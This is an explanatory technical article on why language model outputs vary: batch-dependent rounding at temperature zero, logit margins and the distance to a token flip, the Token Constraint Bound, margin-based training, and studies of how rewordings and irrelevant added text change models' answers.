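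### Longer answers at temperature zero

A long answer has many tokens at which rounding errors can cause a flip. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

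*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing BF16 runs in batches with a batch-independent reference, using five open models on mathematics and programming problems. The token differed at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps, counting only steps up to the first difference in each answer. For four of the models, the reference's token was always among the batched run's top three. For the fifth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to write out long chains of reasoning, about a tenth of the differences involved a token outside the top 50.

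Yuan and colleagues tested the same reasoning model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, using greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 combinations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.71 points. Each AIME 2024 problem accounts for more than three percentage points of accuracy, and on the larger MATH500 set the reasoning model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points.

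In one of the paper's examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The probabilities in the first run correspond to a logit margin of 0.125, which is the spacing between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the logits were in that range, the two tokens were one rounding step apart in that run.

Flip rates like these are hard to compare between studies. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in BF16 and found that batching changed about 54% of the margins of 384-token sequences at batch sizes of 8 and 16, but none at 32. With 512-token sequences, it changed no margins at any of these batch sizes, so someone who tested only that length could conclude that batching does not affect margins.

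### What identical outputs cost

One remedy is to make the order of the additions independent of the batch. The GPU programs that carry out individual operations are called kernels, and a batch-invariant kernel gives the same result for a request whatever else is in its batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that involve long sums. Its matrix multiplication kernel uses one method for every batch size. Its attention kernel divides sums into pieces of a fixed size, instead of fixing the number of pieces. It always splits a sum over 1,000 positions into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, while ordinary software might use four pieces of 250 or another division, depending on how busy the GPU is.

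With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, but generation was slower. Qwen3-8B took 55 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each, and an improved attention kernel reduced this to 42. The new matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than the standard one. The developers had not put much effort into optimizing this early version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the approach to SGLang, another program for serving models.

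Another option is to calculate more precisely. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores a model's weights in 16 bits but does the calculations in FP32. In their tests, FP32 removed most of the variation, but the reasoning model's accuracy on MATH500 still had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. More digits make flips rarer, but two tokens' scores can still be close enough for a tiny error to swap their order. Chu and colleagues timed LayerCast on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it took 354% longer than ordinary BF16.

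Chu and colleagues' MarginGate method applies the gap condition by generating each token in BF16 and recalculating it with a deterministic method only if the margin is below a threshold. On Llama-3.1-8B, it recalculated 18.56% of steps and took 29% longer than ordinary BF16, whereas recalculating every step took 64.6% longer. On the DeepSeek reasoning model, it recalculated about half the steps and was slower than recalculating them all.

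On Llama-3.1-8B, the largest logit change in the calibration runs was 0.91, so by the theorem a threshold of about 1.8 should have been enough. But with a threshold of 2, only 98.3% of answers matched the reference, and the smallest tested threshold at which all of them matched was 4. This does not contradict the theorem, because 0.91 was only the largest change observed among the top 50 logits on a sample of prompts, and logits could change more at other steps. For the same reason, the perfect score at 4 on the tested answers does not guarantee that the next answer will match.

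Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to widen the margins by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems with a penalty for small margins. The penalty reduced the share of answers that changed between batch sizes of 1 and 32 from 53.8% under ordinary fine-tuning to 38.1%, but it also reduced accuracy from 35.9% to 33.1%. The median margin where flips occurred was 0.125 with or without the penalty. The training made near-ties less common but did not reduce the rounding errors, so the remaining near-ties were as likely to flip as before.

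### The dispute over deterministic inference

Thinking Machines Lab regards varying outputs at temperature zero as a fault that engineers should fix. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) disagrees, arguing that a language model defines a probability distribution over answers and that insisting on one repeatable answer hides most of it. The paper distinguishes three goals: bitwise determinism (every run gives exactly the same output), distributional reproducibility (the frequencies of different outputs stay the same) and semantic stability (the meaning stays the same even if the wording varies). It prioritizes the last two, but accepts that bitwise determinism is extremely valuable for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits.

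Their strongest point is that a developer who checks only one greedy answer per prompt would miss two problems. They report that models which look perfectly reliable on this test often fail when the prompt is reworded, and that some rare but dangerous answers appear only after many samples.

This is a good argument against relying on greedy decoding, but a much weaker one against batch-invariant kernels. Developers can use those kernels and still sample at random. If they also fix the random seed, they can reproduce any particular sample, and they can change the seed to get a new one. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical variation, but most of the harms they describe come from giving up sampling.

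Variation from batching is also a poor substitute for sampling as a measure of the model's uncertainty, because it depends on how the server groups requests. In the Feynman test, "New York City" appeared in only 8 of 1,000 answers. But if rounding was enough to change the token, the two options were probably almost tied, and sampling at temperature 1 would have picked them about equally often.

In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the answers while another computes the updates to the model, and small differences in their arithmetic can disrupt training. When Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model without correcting for these differences, its performance collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly both when the two programs matched bit for bit and when the lab used a standard statistical correction instead, so exact agreement was not essential.

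How much a flip matters to users depends on what it changes. Both versions of the Feynman answer were correct, because he was born in Queens, which is part of New York City. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which final answers varied much less than the wording around them. In the AIME results, however, the number of correct answers changed with the hardware and batch size.

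## How far the internal state can move before the top token changes

We can calculate exactly how far the hidden state would have to move before another token ranked first. This takes only one run of the model, rather than the two needed to measure a rounding error, because a single matrix multiplication turns the hidden state into logits.

### The distance to the nearest flip

Let $v_w$ be the top token's output vector, meaning its row of the matrix $W$, and let $v_j$ be a rival's. If a perturbation adds a vector $s$ to the hidden state $h$, the top token's lead over the rival becomes

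$$(v_w - v_j)\cdot(h + s) = (z_w - z_j) + (v_w - v_j)\cdot s$$

For a shift of a given length, the lead shrinks most when $s$ points in exactly the opposite direction to $v_w - v_j$. It then falls by the length of $s$ times the distance between the two output vectors. The shortest shift that lets the rival draw level therefore has length

$$r_j = \frac{z_w - z_j}{\lVert v_w - v_j \rVert}$$

The distance to the nearest flip is the smallest $r_j$ over all rivals. Any shorter shift leaves the top token first, and a shift of exactly this length in the worst direction produces a tie.

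The smallest shift in the internal state that changes the top token may promote a token other than the second-ranked one. Suppose the second-ranked token trails the top token by 1.0 and their output vectors are 2 apart, while the third-ranked token trails by 1.5 and its vector is 5 away from the top token's. The second-ranked token draws level after a shift of 1.0 / 2 = 0.5, but the third-ranked token draws level after a shift of only 1.5 / 5 = 0.3.

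The same thing happens in the " Paris" example, where the hidden state was (2, 1):

| Rival | Logit difference | Distance between output vectors | Shortest shift to a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| " the" | 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| " a" | 3 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| " Lyon" | 4 | 3.04 | 1.32 |

" Lyon" ranks last, but it requires the smallest change in the hidden state to become the top token. Moving the hidden state to (1.78, −0.30) ties " Paris" and " Lyon" at a logit of 2.38, with " the" at 1.49.

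The longest output vector in the example has length 2.24, so a shift of length $d$ changes each logit by at most $2.24d$. The general half-margin condition therefore only guarantees that the top token stays the same for shifts shorter than 1 / (2 × 2.24) = 0.22. The exact distance is about six times larger because its calculation uses the direction of each rival's vector.

The distance to a flip also avoids one of the scale problems of a fixed margin cut-off. Making every output vector ten times longer multiplies both the margins and the distances between vectors by ten, so their ratio, which is the distance to a flip, stays the same. But if the hidden states were ten times longer and the output vectors ten times shorter, every logit would be unchanged and the distance to a flip would be ten times larger. The distance is therefore meaningful only relative to how far hidden states typically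 move.

Llama models, among others, rescale the hidden state just before the final multiplication, which confines it to a curved surface. The nearest point where another token ties with the top one may lie off that surface, so no change earlier in the network can move the state there. The calculated distance is therefore a lower bound on how far the state must move before the top token changes.

One would still need to know how far a change to the prompt can move the hidden state, which again requires bounding every layer.

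### The Token Constraint Bound

In *How Stable is the Next Token?* (ICLR 2026), Liu and colleagues propose a related measure, the Token Constraint Bound, which concerns the whole list of probabilities instead of just the top token's lead.

Under the softmax, raising token $i$'s logit raises its probability $p_i$ at a rate of $p_i(1 - p_i)$, and raising another token $k$'s logit lowers $p_i$ at a rate of $p_i p_k$, where $p_k$ is token $k$'s probability. For example, if " Paris" has a probability of 0.696, adding 0.01 to its logit raises that probability by about 0.01 × 0.696 × 0.304, or 0.002.

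Multiplying these rates by $W$ gives the Jacobian $J$, a table of how fast each probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. The row for token $i$ simplifies to

$$p_i\,(v_i - \mu), \qquad \mu = \sum_k p_k v_k$$

where $\mu$ is the average output vector, weighted by probability. To summarize the table in one number, Liu and colleagues use its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. For a small shift, the change in the probabilities (as the length of a vector) is at most this norm times the length of the shift. Dividing a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ by the norm gives the Token Constraint Bound:

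$$\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2\,\lVert v_i - \mu \rVert^2}}$$

The bound is large when the tokens with substantial probability have output vectors close to the average. This happens when one token has nearly all the probability, because the average is then almost equal to that token's vector. It also happens when the likely tokens have similar vectors. A token with very little probability barely affects the bound, even if its vector is far from the average, because the formula squares the probability.

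In the " Paris" example, the norm is 0.166. With a tolerance of 1.0, which the paper uses in all its experiments, the bound is 6.0. But a shift of 1.32 is enough to make " Lyon" tie with " Paris". The formula gives " Lyon" little weight because its probability is 0.013.

### What a high score leaves out

Part of this discrepancy comes from the tolerance. The smallest change in the probabilities that closes a gap of $m$ moves $m/2$ from the top token to the runner-up and has length $m/\sqrt{2}$. Since no gap exceeds 1, a change of length 0.707 is always enough to produce a tie. A tolerance of 1.0 therefore cannot guarantee that the top token stays the same, whatever the distribution. Liu and colleagues say that the exact tolerance matters little because they only compare scores with one another. That is reasonable for comparisons, but the score is not the distance to a flip.

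Setting the tolerance to $m/\sqrt{2}$ for each prompt doesn't fully solve the problem, because for " Paris" it gives 1.87, which is still more than 1.32. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it assumes the probabilities stay as sensitive as they were at the starting point, but in this example the norm rises from 0.17 to 0.91 by the time " Lyon" ties with " Paris".

A bigger problem is that a distribution can score well because it is flat. If 100 tokens each have a probability of about 1%, a small shift barely changes any probability but can easily change which token ranks first. The table below compares four invented distributions in which the output vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. In the near-ties, the top token's logit is 0.01 higher than every other token's.

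| Distribution | Token Constraint Bound | Exact distance to a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens, near-tie | 2.0 | 0.007 |
| 2 tokens, 0.90 and 0.10 | 5.6 | 1.55 |
| 100 tokens, near-tie | 10 | 0.007 |
| 2 tokens, 0.99 and 0.01 | 51 | 3.25 |

The near-tie between 100 tokens scores higher than the 90% prediction, although a shift about 220 times smaller can change its top token.

The results on Llama-3.1-8B show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues measured how flat each distribution was by its effective vocabulary size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. This size is 100 for 100 equally likely tokens and 1.8 for the " Paris" example.

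| Correlation of the Token Constraint Bound with | 309 diverse prompts | 360 prompts with confident predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Effective vocabulary size | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Logit margin | −0.40 | 0.62 |

Across the diverse prompts, the score mostly measured flatness, and prompts with larger margins tended to score lower, so it is a poor guide to which of two arbitrary prompts has the safer top token. The score did rise with the margin on the confident prompts, but anyone interested in the top token can instead calculate the exact distance from the same output vectors and logits.

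Liu and colleagues also tested the role of the output vectors. They kept the probabilities fixed and moved the vectors of the ten strongest rivals either halfway towards the top token's vector or further away from it. For 90% of prompts, the score rose when the vectors moved closer and fell when they moved away. This supports their point that probabilities alone leave out relevant information. The exact distance also depends on the output vectors. Halving the distance between two of them while keeping their logits fixed doubles the shift needed for a tie.

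Another result fits less well with the hypothesis that effective context produces more stable predictions. Across 16 prefixes for the same continuation, the score rose almost linearly as the prefix's meaning moved away from that of a target prefix (R² = 0.91). Less relevant prefixes may have flattened the next-token distribution, which would raise the score without making the top token any less likely to change.

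The evidence that the score helps people write better prompts is also limited. Liu and colleagues revised instructions and worked examples to raise both accuracy and the score, then tested the new prompts with paraphrases, synonyms and other small edits. On MMLU questions that were difficult for the model, accuracy rose from 40% to 70%, and worst-case accuracy under the edits rose from 15% to 30%. But the paper describes the table with these figures as illustrative of observed trends, and some of the table's averages are incompatible. For the original prompts, the average logit margin is given as 1.5 and the average effective vocabulary size as 1.01. With a margin of 1.5, the runner-up has 22% of the top token's probability, so the effective vocabulary size must be at least 1.4.

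In a separate comparison, prompts optimized with the score had a worst-case accuracy of 65%, against 40% for prompts chosen to make the correct answer as probable as possible. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 72% and 70%. This result is more encouraging, but the first method also selected prompts for accuracy, so it's unclear how much the score contributed.

### A stable answer can be wrong

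None of these measures depends on whether the top token is correct. Liu and colleagues show this with one question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Felix earns $0.25 for each branch he trims, and he earned $60 from 12 trees. The question asks how many branches he trimmed per tree on average, and the answer is 20. The researchers added the irrelevant sentence "Felix works 7 days a week" and tried several ways of prompting the model.

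| Prompt | Accuracy | Logit margin | Token Constraint Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, worked algebra examples | 100% | 3.25 | 8.20 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 0% | 5.23 | 46.97 |
| Irrelevant sentence and "Let's think step by step" added | 0% | 2.09 | 10.95 |
| Irrelevant sentence and an instruction to use algebra, no examples | 0% | 11.29 | 49,450 |

All seven prompts with the irrelevant sentence led to a wrong answer, and each scored higher than the prompt that worked. In the last row, the margin of 11.29 makes the top token about 80,000 times as likely as the runner-up.

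The score of 49,450 exaggerates how much further the hidden state would have to move. It is about 6,000 times the original prompt's score, while the margin is only 3.5 times as large. For a confident prediction, the score grows exponentially with the margin, but the exact distance grows in proportion to it. If the runner-up accounted for nearly all the sensitivity in the last row, its output vector would be about 1.1 from the top token's, and a shift of about 10 would produce a tie, though another token could tie after a smaller shift.

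The timing of the measurement also matters. For GSM8K, Liu and colleagues typically measured stability just before the first token of the final answer, after the model had written out its reasoning. By then, any mistake in the reasoning is already in the context, and the model may only need to copy the result. A large margin at that point doesn't mean that the earlier steps were stable, and a small change to the prompt might still have led to different reasoning and a different answer.

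The model can also be stable when it repeats itself. In another test, the researchers asked it to write "banana" five times and then stop, and measured the score as the output continued. The score dropped sharply at some early steps, often when the runner-up's probability jumped, and later stayed high, which can indicate a repetitive loop. The researchers could have found many of the early drops from the runner-up's probability alone.

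### Training for larger margins

If small margins make flips likely, training models to have larger margins might help. The penalty Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used against batching errors made flips less common but reduced accuracy. Training can also satisfy a penalty on the raw margin just by scaling up all the logits. Two other methods use a different kind of margin or restrict when the penalty applies.

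The first comes from Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues (2026), in *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs*. Their margin concerns attention, whose weights depend on the current position's vector. They treat that vector as the weighted average of earlier ones plus some noise. In a version with one number per position, if the current number changes slightly, the noise term changes at a rate of

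$$m = 1 - aV$$

where $V$ is the attention-weighted variance of the earlier numbers and $a$ depends on the learned weights. If $a$ is 0.2, a variance of 4 gives a rate of 0.2, and a variance of 5 gives zero. At zero, small changes in the current number no longer affect the noise term, so one cannot recover the number from it.

Agarwal and colleagues call $m$ the margin and the positions where it is smallest "support tokens". They add a penalty of $-\log|m|$ to the training objective, which grows without limit as $m$ approaches zero. For full vectors, the determinant of a matrix replaces $m$. The penalty doesn't involve the output vectors or the top token's lead over the runner-up, so it doesn't directly make the top token less likely to change.

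They tested it on a small model with about 27.5 million parameters, which they trained separately on two collections of text. They added random noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens, either independently for each token or along one direction shared by the whole sequence. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make the text as hard to predict. The table shows how many times higher perplexity was with the strongest noise than with none.

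| Training text and type of noise | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, independent noise | 776 | 365 |
| WikiText-103, shared direction | 419 | 273 |
| SimpleBooks-92, independent noise | 413 | 131 |
| SimpleBooks-92, shared direction | 251 | 108 |

Perplexity on clean text barely changed, rising from 15.53 to 15.57 on WikiText-103 and falling from 10.73 to 10.71 on SimpleBooks-92. However, Agarwal and colleagues warn that calculating the exact penalty would take a lot of computation for large models.

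The improvement in the table is large, but both models performed very badly at this noise level. On WikiText-103, independent noise raised perplexity to about 12,000 with ordinary training and 5,700 with the penalty. Guessing uniformly among the model's 8,192 tokens would give a perplexity of 8,192. The penalty also helped at lower noise levels, but by less.

Some of the gain could also come from the penalty spreading out the input vectors, which would make noise of a fixed size matter less. Spreading them out lowers the penalty when $a$ is negative. The experiments used noise rather than edits to the text, and measured perplexity rather than how often the top token changed, so they don't show robustness to rewording.

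*FragileFlow*, the method from Li and colleagues, is closer to the logit margin and does use edited text. It compares the scores of the answer options in multiple-choice questions. During training, it penalizes the probability on wrong options in altered copies of the questions, mainly where the correct option trails or leads only slightly. The penalty is heaviest when the errors follow a pattern, such as several correct answers losing probability to the same wrong option. A second term penalizes differences between the predictions for the original and altered questions, with slight noise added to the model's weights.

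Li and colleagues added this to three existing training methods and tested each on three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and two sets of questions, giving 18 comparisons. The edits introduced typing errors, inserted distracting text or changed the question's format. Their main measure of robustness was accuracy on the answer option the model handled worst. It rose in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and the average change across all 18 was +2.7 percentage points. Accuracy on the original questions changed by between −0.3 and +3.1 points, so there was little sign that the addition reduced it.

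This is evidence of a modest improvement on edited text. Many of the individual gains were smaller than the variation between the three training runs per setting, but the direction of change was fairly consistent. The larger accuracy gain appeared only when Li and colleagues included the second term, so the margin-based penalty doesn't explain all of the improvement. The results also provide little evidence about open-ended answers, where the model chooses from its whole vocabulary at every step.

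The benefit was much weaker against deliberately chosen changes. Li and colleagues also tested an image classifier on images with small alterations that a program had optimized to cause errors. On three datasets, accuracy on the worst category was 0%, 0% and 5.2% without their method, and at best 0%, 0.3% and 5.2% with it.

The paper includes a theorem that bounds the average risk on altered questions, but the bound is too loose to be useful on small datasets. With four answer options and 95% confidence, one term of the bound exceeds 1, the maximum possible risk, unless there are more than about 680 questions for each correct option. This is true even if training leaves the model unchanged. Because the theorem bounds only an average, it also cannot guarantee that a particular answer will survive a particular edit.

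## Reworded prompts and irrelevant added text

Without a useful limit on how far a rewording can move the logits, researchers have mostly studied it by experiment.

In 2021, groups led by Yao Lu and Zihao Zhao reported that a model's answers depended on the order of the worked examples in its prompt. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported that changing a prompt's format while keeping its meaning shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The models they tested are now several generations old.

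Newer models still change their answers. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, tested several models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before answering. For each of four classification tasks, they made about 100 examples of each of 17 kinds of small change, such as swapping letters, using the passive voice or making the style casual. People checked the modified examples and updated the correct answer where a change, such as adding "not", had altered it. They counted a model as unstable on an item if its answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

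Fluent changes to syntax or style did more damage overall than corruptions such as swapped letters. Larger models were more robust only to surface changes like spelling. On some tasks, the reasoning models were less robust than the other models.

### Changed tokens and changed answers

The top token can change even when the final answer does not. For example, a rewording might make a model open with "The answer is B" instead of "B", which changes the first token from "B" to "The".

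The first token can also stay the same while the final answer changes. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to compute 22 / 2 + 9 and choose from ten options, with the correct answer, 20, under H. The reply opened with "A. 19", worked out 20 in its explanation and ended by choosing H. When they put a long run of meaningless text before the question, the reply again opened with "A. 19", but this time it added 11 and 9 to get 19 and never reached the right answer.

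How much sensitivity a study finds therefore depends partly on how it scores replies. Someone who read only the first letter would mark both of these replies wrong and record no change. Zhang and colleagues used another model to identify the final choice in each reply, so they recorded a correct answer turning into a wrong one. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) told models to give only the final answer and compared the output strings, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. Under that rule, "B" and "B." count as different answers.

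Scoring rules like these can exaggerate or hide a model's sensitivity, but they don't explain the arithmetic example, where the model's final number changed.

Another approach is to read the logits of the answer letters right after the prompt, without generating a reply. This measures the next token directly, but it gives little information about a model that was about to write something other than a letter.

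### Approximating the change in log-probability

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, estimate how much one token's log-probability (the natural logarithm of its probability) differs between two prompts with the same meaning. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the model's internal states for the two prompts at some layer, and let $y$ be the token. The gradient lists how fast the token's log-probability changes as each number in the state changes. If the model behaved like a straight line between the two states, the difference would be

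$$\ln p(y \mid h_1) - \ln p(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla \ln p(y \mid h_0) \cdot (h_1 - h_0)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most the length of the gradient times the distance between the states:

$$\lVert \nabla \ln p(y \mid h_0) \rVert \; \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$$

Liu and Chu calculated this product for 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets into 12 prompt templates and used the letter of the correct answer as the token. In Llama 3.2 3B, on the ARC-Challenge science questions, the distance between the states rose from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank across the same layers, but the product still grew.

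They argue that image classifiers tend to pull pictures of the same class together internally, whereas language models push prompts with the same meaning apart. The product therefore never gets close to zero, and nothing forces the two log-probabilities to match. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because the actual difference can be small even when its upper limit is large.

They got more direct evidence by overwriting one prompt's state with the other's partway through the network. In Qwen1.5-4B, the correct letter's log-probability differed by 2.49 on average between prompts, a factor of 12 in probability. Overwriting the state a quarter of the way through reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73. So the gap between the states accounts for much of the difference in output. The stronger effect in later layers is less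 informative, because overwriting the final hidden state would make the logits identical in any model of this kind.

The product falls well short of guaranteeing a top token, partly because it isn't strictly an upper bound. The straight-line formula leaves out a remainder that is negligible when the states are very close. Liu and Chu justify dropping it because the prompts have similar meanings, but their own measurements show that similar meaning does not make the states close. They acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors and plan to add further terms.

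It also covers only one token, while a flip depends on the log-probabilities of two. Even if no token's log-probability could move by more than 2.49, the average change in the Qwen model, the top token would need a lead of almost 5 for the half-margin rule to guarantee that it stays on top. A lead that large makes it about 145 times as likely as the runner-up.

Even an exact version would be no help in advance, because calculating it means running both prompts.

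A large change in log-probability may also leave the model's choice of answer unchanged. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", while others stop straight after the last option. Suppose that after "Answer:" a model gives "B" a probability of 0.6 and "A" 0.3, and that without this cue it puts most of its probability on a line break, leaving 0.05 for "B" and 0.025 for "A". The log-probability of "B" has fallen by 2.48 and the top token is now the line break, but "B" is still twice as likely as "A", so the model may well go on to give the same answer.

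The same caution applies to their finding that, in all but two models, the template explained more of the variation in logits than the question did. A template that raised every letter's logit by the same amount would count as a strong influence but would not change which letter has the highest logit.

The product still has some use as a rough index. Within each model family, the correctness of models with larger products also varied more between templates.

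How far an edit moves the model's state is a less reliable sign of harm. In most of the models Liu and Chu tested, typing errors moved the state further than changes to spacing, capitals or punctuation, and replacing words with synonyms moved it least. Otmakhova and colleagues, however, found that fluent rewrites did more damage. They used much larger models and different tasks, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but an edit that moves the state a long way doesn't necessarily change the answer.

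### The margin as a predictor of failure

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested how well the margin predicts which rewrites will fail. They took 500 MMLU questions, each with six published rewrites, some of which add a distracting statement or recast a sentence as "It was … that …". They read the logits of A, B, C and D at the end of the prompt and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. A rewrite failed if a wrong letter had a higher logit than the correct one. This test compares only the four letters, so some other token may have ranked above all of them.

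Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly, and 193 of their 2,394 rewrites (8.1%) failed. For Gemma 4 31B, 185 of 2,568 rewrites (7.2%) failed.

The researchers compared predictors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed rewrite a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The researchers tested each predictor on questions and kinds of rewrite that they had not used to fit it.

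| Predictor for Qwen3-32B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Straight-line forecast from the middle layer | 0.683 |
| Margin on the original question | 0.869 |
| Margin, shift in the state at the middle layer, and its growth by the final layer | 0.907 |
| Margin, shift at layer 52, and its growth by layer 54 | 0.953 |

The straight-line forecast applies Liu and Chu's approximation to the margin. It forecasts the margin after the rewrite by multiplying the gradient at the middle layer by the shift in the state there. It almost never forecast that the correct letter would lose its lead, although this happened 193 times. At least in this model, what the approximation leaves out is too large to ignore.

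The margin predicts failures much better, even though it uses no information about the rewrite. A question on which the correct letter barely leads is fragile under many kinds of change. But with an AUROC of 0.869, the failed rewrite belongs to the question with the larger margin in roughly 13% of the comparisons.

The margin is also the same for every rewrite of a question, because they all share one original, so it cannot show which rewrites will fail. Of the 93 questions on which Qwen failed at least one rewrite, 92 had at least one other rewrite that it answered correctly. Hu and colleagues compared failed and successful rewrites of the same question and found that the shift at layer 52 was larger for the failed one in 68% of pairs. The shift's growth over the next two layers was larger for the failed one in 78% of pairs, and combining the shift and its growth ranked 81% of pairs correctly.

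These extra measurements require running the rewritten prompt through 54 of the model's 64 layers, so they give very little advance warning. Only the margin can be measured before the prompt is rewritten.

The best predictor also changed with the test. On rewrites of ReClor, a set of logical reading questions, the margin alone had an AUROC of 0.956 for Qwen, compared with 0.926 for the combined score fitted on MMLU. Only 15 of the 604 rewrites failed, so the comparison is imprecise. The combined score also predicted an average failure rate of 10.0%, when the actual rate was 2.5%. AUROC doesn't reflect this error because it measures only how well a score ranks the rewrites.

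A margin can therefore be a good predictor of whether the top token survives a rewrite, but it can't guarantee that it will. Even if no tested rewrite changed the top token when the margin was above some threshold, a new rewrite with a larger effect could.

Some of the rewrites may have changed the question. In an AI-assisted check of 100 questions, Hu and colleagues rejected three of the six kinds of rewrite under a strict standard for preserving the task. Changes to the question don't seem to explain the failures, since the accepted rewrites failed slightly more often (8.6%) than the rejected ones (7.4%). The labels were preliminary, though, and the accepted group included only 19 failures.

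The direction of the shift also mattered, as the geometry of the last layer would suggest. For 72 failed rewrites, the researchers moved the state at layer 54 halfway back towards its value for the original question, which restored the correct letter in 51% of cases. Moving it the same distance in random directions restored the correct letter in about 3%.

A further test suggests that many failures depend on the order of the options as well as the wording. Hu and colleagues took new ReClor questions and presented each rewrite with its options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that failed in at least one order, 28 failed in only one, and none failed in all four. The rewrites probably weakened the correct option's lead enough for a particular order to change the model's answer, since a model that had misunderstood the new wording would be expected to fail in most orders.

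### Irrelevant text and accuracy that stays the same

Added text can change a model's answer even when the question stays the same. Zhang and colleagues put irrelevant text before questions from four benchmarks and tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their main experiment used ten texts made of pseudo-words, each text about 10,000 tokens long. The pseudo-words were random strings of three to eight letters, such as "grfogdm", and the researchers filtered out any that resembled common English.

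For each question, the researchers sampled 20 answers at temperature 1 without the added text and 20 with it (two for each of the ten texts), then compared the share that were correct. The results are changes in each question's accuracy, not counts of flipped tokens. Two batches of 20 answers would differ somewhat by chance, so they estimated that difference from the answers without added text and subtracted it.

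The table gives results for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options. Most of the models ran without reasoning, and gpt-oss-120b and Gemini ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

| Model | Accuracy without added text (%) | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Average change per question, up or down | Average drop in the worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
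| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy on individual questions changed by 4.3 points on average, but its overall accuracy did not change because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

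Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and adding irrelevant text makes 4 of the correct answers wrong and 4 of the wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 80%, although 8 answers have changed. In the worst-hit tenth of the questions, accuracy has fallen by 40 points, because 4 of those 10 answers went from right to wrong. Other answers may have changed from one wrong option to another, which no measure of correctness would detect. Accuracy would also stay at 80% if 20 correct answers became wrong and all 20 wrong answers became right.

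In the real data, too, a few questions accounted for most of the change. Across the models, the tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most made up 88% of the total change. Picking the worst tenth from noisy data exaggerates the drop, so Zhang and colleagues also used half of the answers to identify these questions and the other half to measure the drop. GPT-5.4 still dropped 29 points, so the effect isn't a product of the selection.

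The questions that caused trouble differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, while two halves of the same model's data had an average correlation of 0.73. The effect is therefore repeatable within a model, but testing one model doesn't predict which questions will cause trouble for another. A question's ambiguity didn't help predict the changes either.

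The model's uncertainty weakly predicted how much its results would change. Results tended to change more on questions it answered correctly only some of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.21 when the researchers measured uncertainty and change on separate answers. Uncertainty did not predict whether the change would be an improvement. Similarly, when the model's answer is wrong, a small margin does not predict whether a flip would put the correct answer first.

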